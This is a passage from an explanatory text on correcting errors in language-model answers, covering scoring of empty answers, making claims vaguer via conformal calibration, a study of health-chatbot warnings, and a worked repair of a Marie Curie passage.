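Strict targets also tend to produce empty or uninformative texts, and the usual score counts an empty text as correct. If 50 of 100 texts are empty and 10 of the others contain an error, the score is 90%, but only 80% of the non-empty texts are free of errors. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the share of texts that aren't empty and the accuracy of those texts alone. They also found that small models scored claims against the reference at least as well as language-model judges did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

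### Making claims less specific

Deleting claims doesn't work well for a short answer that makes only one. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make the claim vaguer instead. Their system samples 100 answers to a question and groups them by meaning. It starts with the most common answer, adds the answers closest to it, and writes a claim to cover each larger set. It then uses labelled questions to determine how large the set has to be to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. This guarantee is also probabilistic, because an unlucky choice of labelled questions could make the set too small.

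A model wrongly gave Kyiv as the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman. A broader answer, a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, was also wrong, but the broadest, a major cultural centre of Ukraine, was right. If a model's answers about Curie's birthplace were split among Kraków, Warsaw and Łódź, the system might write that she was born in a large city in what is now Poland.

On SimpleQA, the small model Llama 3 8B could beat GPT-4o's accuracy by giving vaguer answers. The comparison favours the small model, since GPT-4o had to give exact answers. The vaguer answers also became steadily less informative as accuracy rose, and they don't always match the set of answers they are supposed to describe. In a check of 53 questions, about 19% of the answers that a person judged to fit the new claim were outside that set.

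Jiang and colleagues argue that a vague but plain claim is easier to use than a hedged one because readers can tell what it rules out. But a reader planning to visit Curie's birthplace might still prefer "probably Warsaw" to "a large city".

### General warnings and labels on claims

A publisher could leave the text alone and warn readers that it may contain mistakes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, 2026) tested warnings about health answers in a preregistered experiment with 500 adults in the United States. A comparison group of 116 people saw only the usual line "AI can make mistakes" below the chatbot's answers. The other 384 first read a series of cards describing risks of language models, with examples of bad answers. Everyone then saw the same five health conversations.

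People who had read the cards rated their trust in chatbots for health information at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 in the comparison group. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. But people's confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot did not differ significantly (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without). In written comments, many people said they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

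The experiment measured how confident people felt about these decisions, not whether they decided well. Since both groups saw the short disclaimer, the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer has any effect.

A general warning on the Curie passage gives readers as much reason to doubt her Nobel Prizes as her birthplace. A label on one claim, such as "The Nobel Prize website gives Warsaw", identifies the problem and lets readers look it up. Zhou and colleagues didn't test such labels, but the Theta experiment, in which sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, suggests that labels could help. However, readers may assume that every unlabelled claim has passed a check, so a publisher that has checked only some of the claims should mark the ones it has checked.

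### The Curie passage, corrected

With the original verdicts, in which five of the six claims have support, the passage needs only a few changes.

| Original wording | Verdict | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Kraków | Refuted | Replace Kraków with Warsaw |
| Born in 1867; the two Nobel Prizes | Supported | Keep |
| "Undoubtedly" the first woman professor | Supported | Keep the claim and delete "undoubtedly" |
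| "Probably" died of an illness caused by radiation | Supported | Keep "probably", but move it next to the cause |
| Most inspiring life in science | Opinion | Delete |

The result reads:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She was the first woman to become a professor at the University of Paris. She died of an illness probably caused by radiation.

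"Undoubtedly" can be deleted even though the claim is true. The word adds nothing about Curie, and taken literally it means that nobody doubts the claim, which the checker never investigated. It also makes the professorship sound more certain than her year of birth, although the evidence doesn't justify the difference.

"Probably" stays because it matches the Nobel article. In its new position, it no longer seems to cast doubt on whether an illness killed her. The opinion could stay in a personal essay, but changing it to "Many scientists find her life inspiring" would add a factual claim that needs evidence.

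If a language model makes the edits, someone should compare the two versions line by line. A model asked only to remove "undoubtedly" might also change a date, and the old verdicts don't apply to the new wording.
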